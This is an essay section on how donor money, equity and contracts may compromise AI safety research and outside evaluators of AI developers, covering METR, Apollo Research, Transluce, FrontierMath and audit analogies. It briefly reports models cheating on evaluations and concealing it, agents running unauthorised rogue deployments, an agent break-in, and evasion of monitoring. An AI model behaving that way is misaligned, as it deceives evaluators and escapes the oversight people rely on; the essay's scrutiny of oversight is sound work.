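Much AI safety research takes place at nonprofits that avoid company money and rely on donors. For many years the largest donor has been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major donor to safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

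Personal ties add to the financial ones. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. Daniela Amodei is now Anthropic's president, and Karnofsky has since joined the company.

Industrial selection can work through donors as well as companies. A foundation that considers human extinction a real possibility will tend to support researchers who agree, and they will publish more than they otherwise could. The published record can therefore become more alarming even if no grantee exaggerates. The donors' shares could also bias research towards treating Anthropic gently. Together, the two biases would favour the message that AI is very dangerous and that Anthropic is the company to trust with it, which is close to what Anthropic tells investors.

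Some grantees have shown they can resist such pressure. The Center for AI Safety organised the MisAnthropic campaign and MIRI's president signed the statement, although both organisations have received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Nobody has checked whether this independence is typical, and a survey of grantees would miss the groups that donors never funded.

The donors and their grantees have several replies. Open Philanthropy disclosed its ties to OpenAI when it published the grant. Moskovitz has reportedly moved much of his Anthropic holding into a nonprofit vehicle so that he will not personally profit from it. Tallinn has said that he values a company focused on safety but worries that it adds to the proliferation of advanced AI. Among the grantees, AI Impacts has said that money for such work is easy to find, so it does not need to please any one donor.

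Moskovitz's transfer removes his personal gain, but it also makes the amount available for charity depend on Anthropic's share price. AI Impacts' reply is persuasive only if the alternative donors have different interests. If they all own shares in the same company, a group that offends one may offend the others.

The pledge by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their equity could make this problem much larger. The pledge covers about 1.3 billion shares, worth roughly $114 billion at $85 each. The founders can support any philanthropic cause, but if only 1% of the money went to AI safety, that would be more than $1 billion, compared with the about $40 million offered in Open Philanthropy's main call for technical safety research in 2025. Anthropic's gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund could add to this funding.

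The fall in Anthropic's share price after the first day of trading cut the value of the pledged shares by around $16 billion. A safety group that held its reserves in these shares would have lost about 12% of their value within a day and would have a direct reason not to publish a finding that could cause another fall.

Most groups would receive cash and would hardly notice one paper's effect on the share price. They would worry more about the next grant. A researcher who discovers that Claude can evade its monitoring may wonder whether a founder of Anthropic will renew the funding, even if the founder would be delighted to hear about the flaw.

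Safety groups that depended on one source of wealth have already lost promised funding. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX owned a large stake in Anthropic, and its charitable Future Fund promised grants to many people working on AI safety. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund could not pay much of what it had promised, and FTX's bankruptcy managers later tried to recover money from some recipients.

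The founders could avoid most of these problems by selling shares before making grants, committing the money for several years at a time, and letting people with no stake in Anthropic choose who receives it. Since their pledges are not legally binding, outsiders cannot require them to do any of this.

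## How independent the outside evaluators are

An outside evaluator is a body other than the developer that tests a model or audits the developer's safety practices. It usually needs the developer's consent before it can start, whereas a safety researcher with an unwelcome finding can publish it without anyone's permission and look for another donor. But most of the evidence about whether a model is under control is private, so an evaluator with access can give the public better information than the developer's own claims.

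Сизов's *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that Alexander Meinke, who leads research at the evaluation company Apollo Research, thinks a developer should be able to say whether a model ever tried to undermine its own alignment training. At present, outsiders have to trust the company to check carefully and report truthfully. Meinke said recent incidents show that companies do neither by default.

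Until recently, evaluators mostly tested the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators would need to see saved versions of the model from different stages of training and the company's logs. They might have to work inside the company for months, which would give it more ways to influence them.

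A developer can influence an evaluator without asking for anything improper. It can pay fees, provide free access to models, review reports before publication, or offer the prospect of more work or a job. The evaluator's staff may also own shares in the developer.

### FrontierMath

In one well-documented case, which concerned mathematics rather than safety, a developer's contract kept the financial tie itself secret. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a test of hundreds of original problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write it, and the best AI models solved under 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored over 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark.

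In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's funding. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six major contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have privileged access to the problems. Most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied on the forum that "we made a mistake". The contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder, or revealing that OpenAI could see much of the test, until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

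Epoch gave a fuller account later that month. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had their solutions. Epoch was still finalising another 50, and OpenAI would receive those questions but not the answers. Epoch promised to tell future contributors from the start who was paying and who would have access.

When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it, and it scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model differed from the one tested in December, and OpenAI may have given the December model more computing power or tested it on a different selection of problems. But the higher score had circulated for four months before Epoch could publish a check on the public model.

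Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money changed any problem or score. The harm came from the secrecy clause, because readers can't allow for a financial tie they don't know about. Epoch's founders valued openness but still signed the contract, which shows how weak an evaluator's bargaining position can be.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR, the evaluator that Amodei named in his September essay, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It gets most of its funding from donations, has a small contract with the European AI Office, and has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

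METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens", and uses them for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a developer withdrew the free tokens, METR would have to either pay a large bill or do less work.

Personal ties are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Some evaluators have also worked at AI companies. Barnes used to work at OpenAI, as did Tom Cunningham, the economist who accused the company of turning research into advocacy and who is now at METR. Former employees know where to look for problems, but evaluators who hope to work at an AI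 company have a reason to avoid offending it.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement. METR can therefore look both too friendly to Anthropic and too ready to accept its warnings.

Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025), it argues that evaluators should earn a fair market rate, as evaluators in older industries do. It refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and doesn't let staff work on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

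These rules prevent outright bribes, but evaluators can still hope for repeat work. Suppose a developer would renew a $1 million contract with 90% probability after a mild report and 50% after a harsh one. A harsh report would cost the evaluator $400,000 on average, even though neither fee depended on the result. METR would lose no fee in the same position, but it could lose access.

### Government evaluators

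A government can pay for tests out of taxes. The UK AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements, and it said in its 2024 statement of its approach that it is not a regulator and does not declare systems safe. It relies on developers for access to their models, so it needs to stay on good terms with them. British ministers also want AI companies' help. In February 2025 the government signed a memorandum with Anthropic about using Claude in public services.

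The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023, and ABC News reports that it evaluates some of the large companies' models. It receives major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their release, under agreements the companies signed in 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from its name and also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

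CAISI promotes the AI industry abroad, so it has a reason not to embarrass that industry. Its staff also work for an administration that dismisses warnings about AI and has fought Anthropic in court. Political pressure could therefore make their findings more lenient toward one company and harsher toward another.

### What evaluators can publish

In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR normally estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It also noted that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour.

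These findings could embarrass OpenAI, yet the company's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, and that both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

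METR gave similar details about an earlier report, on GPT-5. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions: parts of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of them affected the conclusions. Readers can't check that, but they know what kinds of material are missing.

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI, and they had no right to approve the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to stop.

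But the companies could redact their own information, or leave silently at any time before approving the use of that information. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn after a bad result, the public would not know, and so could not draw Milgrom's inference from its silence. METR also admits that its need for good relationships influenced which redactions it challenged, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

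METR's candour about these limits is a reason to trust its reports more. It also shows how much their independence depends on METR's restraint and the companies' goodwill.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators much the same access as staff. Within days, experts set out their conditions in a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

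EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six received desks, company equipment and internal tools, though Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR will publish its risk assessments and that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate. The equity rule matters more now that Anthropic is publicly listed, because any evaluator can buy its shares.

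Two other organizations on Anthropic's list have stakes other than equity. Accenture, a consulting firm, is already one of its evaluators and has a large business helping clients adopt Claude. It doesn't depend on Anthropic for survival, but a finding that Claude is hard to control would hurt its sales. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which distributes open models that compete with Claude and whose co-founder Thomas Wolf signed the MisAnthropic Statement. Hugging Face would have less reason to go easy on Claude, but critics could question its motives if its findings were harsh.

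OpenAI followed on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four evaluators and rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The table compares some of the two companies' terms.

| Evaluator and host | Money | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No company funding, but free tokens | METR's risk assessments, with some redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI pays for computing | A report on released models only, with some redactions |
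| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Usually charges a market rate | Two reports, with some redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot's access much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but also thinks the programme falls short of the promise. One of the partners, the nonprofit Transluce, agrees, writing in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

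Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member involved and decides on each request for more access. It will let Transluce examine at least one model that exists only inside the company, but Transluce cannot publish results about such models. This ban on publishing is the most serious restriction, because a model can escape control long before its maker sells it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so the public will depend on that committee to act on them.

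Both evaluators negotiated the right to describe what they could not do. Transluce will publish its requests for access and OpenAI's answers. Apollo, which has six people at OpenAI for four months, calls this "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

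This right is valuable because a public refusal invites people to suspect a bad result, which gives the developer a reason to grant the request. The evaluators' first reports will show how often OpenAI refused.

### What happens when someone else pays

Companies in older industries have long paid the people who judge them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, over half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron supplied only about half a percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the partners who served it. AI evaluators have far fewer possible clients than Andersen had.

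Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. But a housing crash would have led to downgrades even if the ratings had been honest. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, better isolates the effect of payment. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors and gave the same bonds lower ratings. The difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's started charging issuers in 1974.

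The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 factories for two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Inspectors repeated some measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy.

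Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particles in their smoke, but the real figure was 59%. Even if every reported violation was genuine, at least 52 of every 93 factories with a clean report, or about 56%, were over the limit. A clean report was therefore very weak evidence that a factory complied, because the chance of a violation was almost as high as it was for factories overall.

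Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest people. But the experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the work together, so it can't show how much AI evaluators would improve if only one of these changed.

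Checking an AI evaluator's work would also be much harder than checking a pollution measurement. An inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again and compare it with a legal limit. There is no agreed way to measure whether a company has its model under control, and a second evaluator would need the same private access as the first.

### Proposed remedies

The most detailed plan so far is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a paper by more than 40 people. It proposes that auditors check developers' safety claims against private evidence. Lead auditors would hold no direct equity in the company they audit. Auditors would also disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms, and wait before moving between auditing and working for a developer. A public body would oversee them and could withdraw their accreditation.

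The plan includes four levels of assurance, so that a brief test and a deep inspection don't receive the same rating. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. For now, even rigorous and fully independent auditors would have to take some of the developer's claims on trust.

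The equity rule is sensible but narrow. It would not cover a consulting firm that sells services built on the model, or an auditor who hopes for a job at the company. The proposed waiting periods address the problem of auditors seeking jobs. Brundage and colleagues also ask for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. Several of them work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could all gain from more auditing.

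*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that the think tank RAND wrote with outside partners, shows how to deal with evaluators' financial interests. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems, and two of the three own equity in it. The paper discloses that Irregular's researchers helped design the method, and it lists the recommendations that could expand the company's market, including standards for testing and auditing. It makes a similar disclosure about another author's start-up. RAND gave the disclosure statement to the peer reviewers, who had no financial interest in the outcome, and asked them to look for features of the method that might favour the authors.

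Readers of that statement know which recommendations to examine, and someone without the same interest has already examined them. This is much more than the bare warning in the coin-jar experiments. But the statement is incomplete because it doesn't discuss another author's employer, Palo Alto Networks, a large security company that could also profit from more spending on AI security.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its work at OpenAI. A shared standard would have helped Epoch, which could have told OpenAI that no serious evaluator accepts secret funding. But a developer can still choose an evaluator that ignores the standard, unless customers or regulators refuse to accept the result.

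Developers could pay into a common fund for evaluations, or a government could pay for them. Either would remove the link between a company's fee and the report on that company. METR already comes close to this because it has many donors, including the UK AI Security Institute. But its experience shows that independent funding solves little on its own, since it takes no company's money and has still held back some criticisms to protect its working relationships.

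Gujarat's experience is most encouraging about having a third party assign evaluators, because an auditor the company didn't choose has less reason to please it. But Gujarat's factories had to accept an audit, whereas an AI developer can currently refuse to admit an assigned evaluator it dislikes, so assignment would need legal force. The pool of qualified evaluators is also small. If the same four or five groups rotate among a handful of developers, each will soon have friends and former colleagues at all of them.

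Shayne Longpre and colleagues pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers' terms of use can forbid the tests that would expose a model's flaws. Researchers who run them risk losing their accounts or being sued. The paper proposed that developers promise not to punish good-faith research, and Brundage and colleagues want similar protection for auditors who follow established practice. These protections would help the testers who are freest of company influence because they don't need a company's invitation. Those testers would still see only the product that customers see, so they could find a failed safeguard in a released model but not an escape attempt during training.

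### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. That duty appears in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to use qualified, independent outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or a proper search finds nobody suitable. They also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test and publish responsibly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta declined. The European AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and its power to enforce the rules on these models began in August 2026.

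Under California's SB 53, a large developer must describe in its published safety plan how it uses outside assessors, and must report how far they were involved in assessing each new frontier model. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The signed version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

Neither state's law would therefore stop Anthropic or OpenAI from ending its outside evaluations. But SB 53 requires developers to follow their own published plans, so a company whose plan promised outside evaluation would first have to change the plan and publish its reasons.
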